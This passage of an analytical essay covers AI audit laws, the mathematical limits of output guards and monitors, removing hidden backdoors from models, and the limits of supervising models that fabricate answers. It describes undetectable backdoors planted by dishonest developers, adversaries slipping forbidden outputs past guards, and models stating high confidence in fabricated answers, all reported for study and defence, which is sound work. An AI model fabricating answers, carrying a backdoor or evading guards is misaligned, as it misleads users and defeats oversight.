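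The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. People will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register.

Legislators weakened one of this law's safeguards before the final version. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final version mentions a ban on seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company the following year may still audit it leniently, although a general rule against interests that impair objectivity might cover some of these cases.

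BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that SB 813 could lead California away from international standards. A developer might then need several assessments of the same model. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the two laws as a first step towards audit requirements. It also reports that members of both parties introduced a federal bill in July.

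| Law | Start | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Records of events while the system operates, which may include harmful outcomes |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | January 2028 | Procedures, and whether the company follows them |
| Illinois SB 315, incident reports | January 2027 | The most serious outcomes |
| California SB 813 | First steps by January 2028 | None from developers who stay out; otherwise it depends on the assessor's methods |
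| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | The auditor's identity, independence and conduct |

None of these provisions requires anyone to establish how a model turned an input into an output.

### Judging a model by its results

A former chief regulator defends this approach for banks in *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*. Banks use value-at-risk models to estimate a loss that they should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in 100. If such a model performs badly, risk managers can trace the fault to a component, such as an out-of-date series of prices, and repair it. They can't do this with generative models, so the former regulator wants governance of those models to focus on outcomes that people can act on, rather than on interpretability.

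Bank supervisors already use one rule of this kind. In a backtest, they compare a model's daily estimates with the bank's actual results. Over 250 trading days, a correct model of the one-in-100 daily loss should underestimate the actual loss on 2.5 days on average. Under the Basel Committee's international rules, five or more such days can oblige the bank to hold more capital, even if nobody has found a fault in the model. A correct model would still have five or more such days about 11 per cent of the time, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

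In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator issued guidance telling banks to assess whether a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. A bank can monitor a generative model and check many of its outputs, but showing that the design is sound would be much harder because the model does not rest on assumptions that somebody wrote down.

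Governing by outcomes works well for trading losses because they are frequent and the bank learns of them every evening. The airline might never hear about a passenger who believed a false letter, paid for a new ticket and did not complain. For the harms covered by the Illinois act, counting outcomes would mean waiting for a catastrophe, so regulators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests and procedures, whose connection to those harms is uncertain.

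### Do audits change behaviour?

The Illinois act requires a company to follow its framework as well as publish it. If the framework requires a security test before every release, an auditor can compare the list of releases with the test records and find any release that the company did not test. This partly answers critics of audits, who say that a company can pass by writing an impressive framework and filing the right minutes while its model remains as dangerous as before. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from developers' own documentation to independent verification.

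The objection is harder to answer when a company's framework is weak. The act requires companies to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets them decide how high to set them. A company that sets a high threshold and applies it faithfully could pass its audit, while a company with stricter rules and one missed test would have to explain a deviation. Readers of the published reports would need to compare the frameworks as well as the audit results, and redactions may make that difficult.

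Supporters of audits reply that people behave differently when others can trace a decision to them. This is plausible, particularly for a senior manager who expects an outsider to ask about a release next year. But the airline's log already linked employee 31 to the voucher letter, and the employee still approved it after four seconds. Recording a name probably changes little if the person has no time to review or expects no consequences.

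Some of the best evidence that outside scrutiny can work comes from an older kind of AI. Mökander and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that commercial programs for guessing people's gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved the programs after the results came out, which suggests to Mökander and colleagues that poor risk management had been the main problem.

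In a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three companies named in the first study. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, provide a rough comparison group, with error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The five companies may have differed in other ways, and those named may have concentrated on the published test. Even so, publicity probably explains a good part of the improvement.

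These researchers needed only the access that a customer has. They had a correct label for every photograph and published each company's score. An Illinois auditor will see far more of the company but will mainly report on procedures, in a document that the company may redact. Their success is therefore better evidence for public tests of finished products than for confidential reviews of a developer's controls.

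Broader evidence about what companies do after a failure is mostly descriptive. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract any corrective actions. They found actions in 6,893 articles and assigned them 23,994 labels from 32 categories. About 40 per cent of the labels belonged to categories missing from an earlier list based on published frameworks. The new categories include withdrawing a feature, court orders, compensation, restrictions on sales and "Avoidance & Denial", in which an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that harm occurred.

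These figures cannot be used to answer the question in the study's title, because the researchers counted how often the press reported each kind of response and did not measure whether similar incidents became rarer afterwards. Denying responsibility, the last category, may protect a company from a lawsuit without repairing anything. News coverage also favours dramatic failures and public responses, so the data would omit an airline that quietly added a monitor after an internal complaint, even if the monitor worked perfectly.

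A better test would compare rates of harm before and after audits, and between audited companies and similar unaudited ones. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents, which will provide some data for this. But few companies are large enough to need an audit, and qualifying incidents should be rare. Several years without a reported incident could mean that the audits work, that the risk was already low or that companies failed to report incidents.

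## Mathematical limits on checking outputs and models

An airline that finds false promises in its letters may lower the error rate by training a better classifier, adding a second judge or hiring an auditor. For some rules, though, no program can check every possible output correctly, however much it is improved. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute, identifies many of these rules.

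### Questions that no program can always answer

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly for every text. "Does this letter contain the word 'voucher'?" is decidable because a program can search the letter for the word.

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Running the program settles this only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it may stop the next day or never.

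Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed, called Halts. We could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts returns, so Halts is wrong in this case and cannot exist as described.

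Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Some cases are still easy, and anyone can see that a program that prints the date and ends will stop.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the behaviour. Rice's original theorem concerned the results that programs return. A program can also delete a booking and then run forever without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for actions.

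No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would delete a booking. Such a checker could also determine whether any program P halts, which Turing proved impossible in general. It would only need to check a new program that runs P without carrying out P's actions and then deletes a booking. The new program deletes the booking exactly when P halts, so the checker's verdict would also show whether P halts. The same proof works for sending an email or any other behaviour.

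Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. It also does not cover whether a program will delete a booking within its first million steps, because a checker can run the program for that many steps in a sealed copy of the system and see whether it deletes one.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues use these ideas to work out when a guard, a program that checks a finished output before release, can be exact. They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a random seed into an output, and a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. The guard reads the prompt and the output, and always either blocks or passes the output.

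Their theorem assumes that the model can emit every finite string, given a suitable prompt and seed. It then has two parts:

- A decidable policy has an exact guard, and an undecidable one has none.
- Under an undecidable policy, all guards misjudge infinitely many outputs, and the sound ones do so by blocking infinitely many permitted outputs.

One direction of the first part works as it does for monitors: the guard runs the program that decides the policy and blocks accordingly.

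For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists. The guard needs a prompt as well as a text, so a program that checks whether a given text is forbidden must first find a prompt that produces it. The program runs the model on one combination of prompt and seed after another until the text appears. This search always ends because the model can emit every string. The program then passes the prompt and text to the guard, which classifies the text correctly because it is exact. This program decides the policy, so the policy is decidable.

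To prove the second part, suppose a guard for an undecidable policy were wrong about only 12 texts. A programmer could list those 12 with the right verdicts and use the guard for everything else. The result would decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number, so the guard must make infinitely many mistakes. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it can only make mistakes by blocking permitted ones.

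The argument applies to any guard that is a program, including a language model. Adding random choices doesn't help, because for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on at least one output.

An operator might instead build the rule into the generator, as masking does with a grammar. But if no program can list the permitted outputs one after another, any model that emits only permitted outputs must leave out infinitely many of them.

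Amer and colleagues also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no program can tell from the code of every possible guard whether that guard is sound. This holds even for a simple ban on the word "voucher". Suppose a guard runs an unrelated program P for as many steps as the letter has characters, then passes the letter if P has halted by then and blocks it otherwise. If P never halts, the guard blocks everything and is sound. If P does halt, the guard passes every letter above a certain length, including those that mention vouchers, so it is unsound. Deciding whether this guard is sound therefore means deciding whether P halts. An auditor can still prove that a particular, sensibly written guard is sound.

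### Phrases, arithmetic and programs

Small changes in a rule can make it decidable or undecidable.

| Rule | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block any text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can search the text in one pass |
| Block false statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes | A known procedure settles every such statement |
| Block false statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication, and no true ones | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
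| Block any program that would delete a booking within a million steps | Yes | A checker can run it for a million steps |
| Block any program that would ever delete a booking | No | Rice's theorem |

A guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly, but a list that contains "full refund" does not block "we will return all your money". The list can also include patterns, such as one word that appears without another directly after it. The guard still enforces only the listed phrases and patterns, and the airline may have meant to ban more than those.

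Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. Amer and colleagues use this to show that no program can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic, or exactly the false ones. A guard that blocks every false statement of arithmetic must therefore also block infinitely many true ones.

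A guard can enforce the rule that a statement may be published only if it comes with a valid proof in a proof assistant such as Lean. This rule is decidable because checking a finished proof is mechanical. If the axioms are true, the guard is sound, but it also blocks any true statement for which nobody has yet supplied a proof. Mathematicians who use proof assistants already accept this limitation.

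Running a program that deletes a booking will eventually reveal the deletion, but running one that never does may not confirm this, because the program may never stop. An operator who needs certainty can instead use a monitor, which can be exact for named actions it can observe and block. That doesn't help when the harm lies in handing over a text, because the monitor has to determine whether a letter is forbidden before the passenger receives it, just as a guard does.

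Amer and colleagues also consider rules about a message's effect on its reader. They prove that such a rule is undecidable if the reader carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. No real reader does this, and they say that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

The airline's rule, "No letter may mislead a passenger", is neither decidable nor undecidable, because nobody has defined exactly which letters it forbids. The airline could narrow it to "No letter may name a policy that is missing from our list", which is decidable. Checking letters against that version would have caught the invented medical policy, but it would pass a letter that misstates a real policy.

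### What the theorem leaves possible

Deployed models stop at a length limit, so they can emit only finitely many strings. An exact guard therefore always exists in principle, since it could look up each output in a table of correct verdicts. Even for short messages, this table would be far too large to build. A shorter program might do the same job, but the theorem does not establish how much computation it would need.

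For an undecidable policy, however, no algorithm can produce the correct guard for every length limit. If one could, we could judge any text by generating the guard for its length and running it. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works at every length, but it does not show that a deployed assistant can have no perfect guard.

Amer and colleagues cite work that uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned with human aims. This does not rule out verifying a particular model. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct, for example, although no program can decide the correctness of every program. If a language model's input and output lengths are limited, testing every prompt with every possible random draw would settle whether it ever breaks a decidable rule. The question is therefore decidable, although there are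 too many cases to test in practice.

The theorem sets no minimum for a guard's average error. Suppose, for example, that 10 million different letters account for 99.9 per cent of what the airline's assistant is likely to write. A guard that passes the permitted letters on this list and blocks everything else is sound, and it would wrongly block a letter less than 0.1 per cent of the time. It would still misjudge infinitely many possible letters, almost none of which the assistant would ever write. But somebody has to label the 10 million letters correctly, and no single algorithm can do this for every list if the policy is undecidable.

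Where some users deliberately try to defeat the guard, Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α · σ · λ

α is the probability that the user is an adversary, σ is the probability that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss from such an output. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed and each success costs at least $400, the expected loss is at least 20 cents per conversation, or $200,000 per million conversations. Ordinary passengers may never encounter a mistake, even as these losses accumulate. The bound also holds for decidable policies if the guard is imperfect.

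Blocking every output is sound under any policy, but less drastic restrictions can also give guarantees. If the airline accepts only programs that can be shown from their text to finish within a known number of steps, it can run each one in a sealed copy and see what it does. Requiring a certain layout doesn't help, because a program can follow the layout and still compute anything.

Soundness does not measure the harm done by what a guard withholds. A guard that blocks every letter about illness will never pass a false medical promise, but it may block a warning that a passenger should not fly so soon after an operation. Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment has to count such losses. A guard would need to be exact to pass every permitted output that might prove indispensable. It may well be possible to meet a weaker requirement, that the guard pass at least one adequate warning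 in each such case.

### Guards that exist but take too long

Researchers had found related limits earlier. Amer and colleagues cite Fred Cohen's 1980s proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is a virus. In 2006, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed that checking programs before they run can enforce a rule exactly only if the rule is decidable. More recently, Glukhov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to language models whose outputs describe programs. They also pointed out that a user can combine several permitted answers into something forbidden, which the exact-guard theorem does not cover.

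Computability theory concerns whether a guard can exist at all, while cryptographic results concern what a guard can do in a reasonable amount of time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are serious computational barriers to filtering both the prompts a model receives and the answers it gives. An exact filter may therefore exist in cases where no efficient one does.

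The paper concludes more broadly from this that developers cannot make a system safe by leaving judgment to a filter separate from the model. The mathematics supports this as a claim about provable safety. Like the theorem on exact guards, it does not establish how often a particular filter fails in ordinary use, so the airline still has to measure that by testing.

### A proposed law of certainty and scope

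In 2025, the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a much more general limit in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*. A pocket calculator can be provably right because it does very little, while a model that accepts any text or photograph makes mistakes. Floridi suggested that this difference reflects a law, which he expressed with two quantities.

He defines the certainty of a system M by its worst input:

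C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)]

Here f(x) is the system's answer to input x, and Spec(x) is the correct answer. The "sup" term is the highest error probability over all inputs. A system that is always right has a certainty of 1, but a single question that it always gets wrong lowers its certainty to 0, even if it answers a million others perfectly.

The scope is

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where I is the set of possible inputs, O is the set of possible outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits usually have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will reproduce them.

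The conjecture says that a universal constant k exists such that, for every "sufficiently expressive" AI system,

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

In a footnote, Floridi adds that k is greater than 0 and less than 1. A system with a scope above k therefore cannot have perfect certainty and must sometimes be wrong, however well its developers train it.

Floridi does not prove the trade-off, but he supports it with established results, such as the undecidability of program verification and the finding that richer logical languages make automatic reasoning harder. If forced to choose, he says, he would guess that it is an "empirical regularity" rather than a theorem.

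He also concludes that designers should build a small, formally verified core and surround it with learned components that handle messy input, with buffers or fallbacks between the two. In his example, a self-driving car has a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The airline's monitor and language model follow the same pattern. The guarantee covers only the core. If the network fails to recognise a pedestrian, the controller may respond correctly to its input and still not brake.

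Floridi recommends that regulators ask for risk to be measured and managed rather than for a promise of no accidents. He would also like evaluators to report both how many situations a system covers and how reliable it is in them, because a single score may not show that the test was narrow.

### Immediato's disproof

In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) initially accepted the intuition but criticised its formal version. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every piece of data, so engineers have no general way to measure a system's scope. He also objected that the formula treats certainty and scope as properties of the machine alone, although they depend on the people and surroundings it works with. In July 2025, he thought the formulation could not be "proven or disproven". Floridi had meanwhile corrected errors in the formula, and in December Immediato published a disproof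 of the corrected version in *No Universal Hyperbola* (2025).

Kolmogorov complexity comes in two main variants, and Floridi does not say which he means. Immediato shows that the conjecture fails with both.

Prefix complexity allows only programs in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell where each one ends. The disproof for this variant takes four steps:

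1. The empty program, with a length of zero bits, is the beginning of every program. If it were valid, no other program could be, so it is not valid.
2. Every valid program is therefore at least one bit long. This makes K(I) and K(O) at least 1 each, and S(M) at least 2.
3. A calculator that is always right has C(M) = 1, so C(M) · S(M) is at least 2.
4. The conjecture requires this product to be at most k, which is less than 1. The calculator violates it.

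Any system with a certainty of at least ½ also violates it, since ½ × 2 = 1. The formula therefore excludes the small, reliable systems meant to illustrate one end of the trade-off.

Plain complexity drops the restriction on programs, so the argument about the empty program no longer works. Immediato uses a counterexample instead. There are only finitely many programs up to any given length but infinitely many finite sets of possible outputs, so some such set O has a complexity above, say, 1,000 bits. For any finite set of inputs, a table can list one correct answer from O for each input. A system that looks up its answers in this table is always right, so its certainty is 1. Its scope is above 1,000, and so is the product of the two.

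The conjecture would still be false with a larger k. With k = 10, the four steps above would no longer produce a contradiction, but a lookup table can have a scope above 10 or any other number. Measuring certainty by the average input instead of the worst one would not make the conjecture true either, because a system that is always right scores 1 on both measures.

### Does a lookup table count?

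Floridi could reply that a lookup table is not "sufficiently expressive". He uses the phrase to exclude "trivial computational devices with extremely restricted domains", but gives no test for which systems it excludes, so Immediato had to define his own class, called admissible mechanisms. It contains every system that has finite, non-empty sets of inputs and outputs and gives an output for each input. This class is broad enough to include devices that nobody would call AI.

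Floridi defends the broad class by arguing that a narrower one would leave out the finite systems that motivated the conjecture. This argument is persuasive for prefix complexity. His examples of high certainty include Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and programs that solve logic problems. If these are expressive enough to count and their certainty is at least one half, they violate the inequality. If they are not expressive enough, the conjecture does not cover them, and its claim about systems with perfect certainty applies to no system.

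The defence is weaker for the lookup table. Somebody could define "sufficiently expressive" to cover only systems such as GPT-4, and the inequality might be true. It would mean that every such system has some input on which it is wrong more than half the time. This is plausible, but it is no longer a trade-off, because there would be no reliable systems to compare with.

Measuring scope by Kolmogorov complexity causes a further problem, because it measures how hard a set is to describe rather than how much the set contains. A program of a few lines can list every text of up to a million characters, so that enormous set has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity. A list of 1,000 random serial numbers has a far higher complexity. If a language model's inputs are all the texts it accepts, the complexity of its input set, K(I), is small, although Floridi expects it to be very large.

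Floridi mentions Alberto Messina's suggestion to use Shannon's measure of information instead, which does grow with the number of equally likely possibilities. A similar inequality would still fail, because a program that copies its input is always right if copying is its task, however varied its inputs are.

This last example also suggests why the informal idea is partly right. People can prove that a program correctly copies a text or counts its words, even though the inputs vary widely, because the correct answer is easy to specify. "Write a kind reply to this passenger" has no single Spec(x) with which to compare the answer. In practice, tasks with very varied inputs often lack a precise specification, and then there is nothing definite to prove. This may be as common as Floridi thinks, but the disproof shows that it does not follow from the size of the task alone.

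His recommended design does not depend on the inequality. The airline's monitor has its own proof that it blocks refunds on flown flights, and that proof holds whether or not a universal constant k exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A mathematician can sometimes guarantee a result even when nobody can check the model that produced it. The clearest example concerns backdoors, hidden behaviour that a dishonest developer plants in a model. A tax authority might buy a model that detects fraudulent returns with 90 per cent accuracy, without knowing that the developer built it to approve the returns of certain people. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

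Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can still remove such backdoors in some simple cases. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an older idea called self-correction. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. A user can find 27 + 58 without asking for that sum directly. They pick a random number, such as 64, and have the program compute 27 + 64, which gives 91, and 58 − 64, which gives 94. They then have it add the two results to get 85, the right answer.

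Each of the three calculations has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, at least when the program works with a large range of numbers. The user still doesn't find out whether the program would have got 27 + 58 wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number. Suppose the correct ticket price is a linear function of 50 variables, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A buyer wants the price for one input but fears that the developer has tampered with the model's answer there. The buyer picks two random points on a straight line through that input and asks the model for the prices at those points. If it predicts $120 at a distance of 2 from the input and $130 at a distance of 3, extending the trend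 back gives $100 at the input itself. The buyer repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results.

Choosing the points is the hard part of the proof. Each point, taken alone, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the range of possible inputs. A model that is accurate almost everywhere is then probably accurate at that point too, whatever the developer has done elsewhere. An existing defence called randomised smoothing queries the model only at points close to the input, so it fails against this kind of attacker, who can tamper with the whole neighbourhood.

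The method reduces precision. With 50 variables, the basic version guarantees a result within $10 only if the model is accurate to within one cent on nearly all inputs. The attacker can still choose where in that $10 margin the answer falls. If the noise in the true prices is harmless, an improved version uses some fresh, correctly labelled examples to limit the loss of precision and stop the attacker from pushing the expected answer up or down.

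The paper covers three classes of function:

| Correct answers are close to | Method | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Two random points on a line with the input | A corrected answer for one input |
| A polynomial, which may also contain powers and products of the variables | More points on the line, depending on the highest power | A corrected answer for one input, with a much greater loss of precision at high powers |
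| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no variables, such as a shallow decision tree | Find the few strong patterns in the model's answers, then measure their strength on fresh data | A complete new model |

In the last case, the suspect model serves only to identify which patterns matter. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same patterns, so the attacker's choice of model has almost no influence on the new model.

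All three methods need a model that is accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a small random sample. They also assume that the correct answers are close to a function of the stated class, that the inputs follow a known, uniform distribution, and that the attacker controls only the model. The buyer usually has to take these assumptions on trust. But the proofs assume nothing about how the model works inside, and the buyer needs only its answers.

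The method guarantees that the corrected answers will be essentially those of a clean model the buyer would have accepted, though such a model can still make ordinary mistakes. The buyer could also get a clean model by training one from scratch, so the method is worth using only if it takes fewer resources. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is impossible for functions without structure, because the answers to other inputs then contain no information about the answer to the input that matters.

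They call their results preliminary and leave open whether broader classes of real-world data have the necessary structure. If a price is a linear function, its values at two points determine its value at any third, but there is no known way to work out the right reply to one passenger from a model's replies to randomly chosen others.

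## Whether reliance on a model requires knowing how it reaches its answers

A buyer who corrects a model's prices with a proven method doesn't need to know how the model works, because the proof covers the corrected prices. The airline has no such proof for its letters, only test results, a monitor, a log and perhaps an auditor's report. None of these describes how the model turns a passenger's message into a reply. Philosophers disagree about whether the airline can reasonably rely on the model without that knowledge.

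### Opacity in practice and essential opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for judging the result. This opacity can end, for example when a new airline employee reads the code of the booking program. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, because of their nature, they can never know all of these elements. Humphreys argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

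"Impossible" here means beyond human limits, not logically impossible. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, read Humphreys as saying that people have finite time, space and mental capacity, and that some calculations exceed all three. They restate his definition in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to someone who doesn't have access to all the steps that justify its result and can't survey them.

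A language model fits this description well. Anyone who has the weights can use software to record every arithmetic step. But a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token. A 300-token letter therefore takes about 4.8 trillion operations, and a person who checked one every second without sleeping would need about 150,000 years.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, doubts that every addition in a simulation is "epistemically relevant". If the relevant elements are large, such as one complete stage of the simulation, a scientist can know them all, but it is unclear why anyone needs to know elements as small as single additions. Humphreys himself quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that supports this doubt. Weinberg said that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of data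 in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature.

The doubt is stronger for language models than for simulations. A climate simulation starts from equations that scientists accept, so checking every step would show that its result follows from those equations. Checking all 4.8 trillion steps behind a letter would show only that the computer had run the weights correctly, which a cryptographic proof of inference can already show. It would not justify the letter's promise of a voucher, because nobody has accepted the weights as assumptions about refunds.

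Beisbart suggests that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, a good summary can reduce opacity even if nobody follows the arithmetic. No human reader will be able to follow a language model's individual steps, and we don't yet know whether researchers can find a shorter description that explains its letters. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the observer's limits, so greater human ability might not be enough to remove it.

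### The case that outside checks leave the process unknown

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Grammars, solvers, monitors and output classifiers work from a model's inputs and outputs, sometimes with outside facts such as a flight's status.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same output from the same input.
3. A check that uses only inputs, outputs and outside facts gives the same verdict whichever process occurred.
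4. Its verdict therefore does not establish which process produced the output.

This argument is valid, and its second premise is plainly true for a single letter. The refusal, for example, was correct, but the model may have given it only because the passenger wrote in Spanish.

Outside checks can reveal more when they cover many letters. For example, the airline can send the same claim in several languages to rule out particular bad processes. But it has to think of those processes first, and several others may still fit the results.

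The first premise does not cover safeguards that read the model's internal activations. To conclude that the airline should not rely on its assistant, one must also assume that nobody should rely on a process they don't understand. Computational reliabilists reject that assumption.

### Startari's claimed theorem

Startari (2025) makes a stronger claim in *TLOC*, where he says he has proved that nobody can tell whether a language model has obeyed a condition or merely simulated obedience. He self-published the paper through open archives. He describes it as peer-reviewed but names no journal.

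Startari's example is a model instructed to respond only to legally valid requests. It refuses to help someone falsify their income for a loan, which looks like obedience. It also refuses to explain how to report freelance income, though that request is legal. He interprets the first refusal as a learned pattern rather than the result of assessing the law.

In his notation, C(x) is 1 if the condition holds for the prompt x, and π(x) is the sequence of internal activations that x produces. Obedience requires a compliant output and an internal evaluation of C(x) that led to it. His proof sketch assumes that:

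- the model chooses its output by estimated probability;
- the condition holds for this prompt;
- the output appears to comply;
- nobody can read the activations as statements in a logical system;
- the activations contain no function that computes C(x).

He concludes that no observer can prove that the model evaluated the condition.

The last assumption defeats the purpose of the theorem, which was supposed to show that nobody can tell whether a model's obedience is simulated. If the activations contain no function that computes C(x), the model did not evaluate the condition, so anyone who accepts the assumption already knows that its obedience was simulated.

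Startari defends the assumption by arguing that activations cannot preserve yes-or-no functions because they are continuous quantities that training has adjusted to fit statistics. Neither property rules out such functions. A unit can compute "A and B" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1 by adding them, subtracting 1.5, and outputting 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. Training can find weights that do this, and ordinary computer chips compute logic with continuous voltages.

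Without that assumption, the remaining claim is that a person who can't read the activations can't prove from a compliant output that the model evaluated the condition. This is true, but it repeats the argument about outside checks. It is also no longer a permanent limit on language models, because researchers may learn to read more of the activations. Startari accepts that the theorem would fail for any model if someone could reconstruct how it evaluated the condition.

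He exempts hybrid systems with explicit rule-checking modules, although he calls such modules only a partial remedy. The exemption gives the airline what it needs for the rule on flown flights, because the airline's monitor evaluates the condition in code that people can read and the model doesn't have to evaluate it.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, state their assumptions more precisely and check their main deductions in Lean. They call a model honest if, with high probability, it answers correctly when a correct answer exists and declines when none does.

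Their first theorem assumes that the model's output probabilities depend only on the question. It also assumes a question that has an answer in one possible world and none in another. Their example asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model reports its conclusion, and if it doesn't, an honest model declines. Each response needs a probability of at least 1 − ε in its own world, where ε is less than one half. Since the question is the same, so are the probabilities, and they have to satisfy

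p(correct answer) + p(declining) ≥ 2(1 − ε) > 1

With ε at 0.1, the two probabilities would add up to at least 1.8, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but a deployed model has to be honest in only one world, and its training depends on which world that is. If the study existed, the training data might mention it, and the model would then have different weights. The theorem also doesn't depend on what a supervisor can observe, and would hold even if the supervisor could read every activation. The theorem does not apply if the model can search a library, because its output can then depend on what the search returns.

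The second theorem covers models that consult documents. It assumes that a supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking, and that it would take more than this to tell whether a particular plausible answer is true or invented. The supervisor therefore observes the same thing in both cases. The reward and the expected change to the model's weights depend only on that observation, so they are also the same. Mason and Anand conclude that no training method can teach the model to give this answer when it is true and decline when it isn't.

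Lean confirmed only that the changes to the weights are equal under these assumptions. The paper acknowledges that the final step, from equal changes to the impossibility of learning, is informal, and there are two reasons to doubt it:

- The model reads different documents in the two cases, so the same reward would normally change its weights in different ways. The proof excludes this by assuming that the change depends only on what the supervisor observes.
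- The model could learn from questions that are cheap to check that it should decline when the documents support no answer. It might then do the same for expensive ones, although nothing guarantees this.

The paper also describes its subject as supervision after deployment and leaves retraining outside its scope, which is odd for a theorem about learning.

A narrower result still holds despite these objections. A supervisor cannot distinguish two cases that come with the same text and the same outside information, and adding a second judge who sees only the supervisor's verdict doesn't help. This limit doesn't apply to a supervisor who can look up the answer. The letter about the medical policy reads just as well whether or not the policy exists, but an employee with a list of the airline's policies can check in a minute whether it does. The employee can therefore verify the letter's content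 without knowing anything about how it was produced.

### Exporting the model's uncertainty

Mason and Anand suggest that providers supply more than text. Their main proposal is to export the entropy of each token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

If one token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.10.

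They put 200 questions to each of four small models. Half of the questions had no answer because they concerned invented people, future events or citations that do not exist. They scored each signal by how well it ranked answerable against unanswerable questions, with 0.5 again for guessing. Entropy scored 0.757, answer length 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence predicted accuracy worse than guessing, with scores between 0.28 and 0.36, because they reported most confidence in their fabrications. Schliesser quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making a similar complaint, that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately.

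The researchers then used each signal to choose which answers to check and replaced any fabrication they found with a refusal. Without checks, 75.8 per cent of the responses were correct.

| Share of answers checked | Correct, chosen by length | Correct, chosen by entropy | Correct, entropy plus citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

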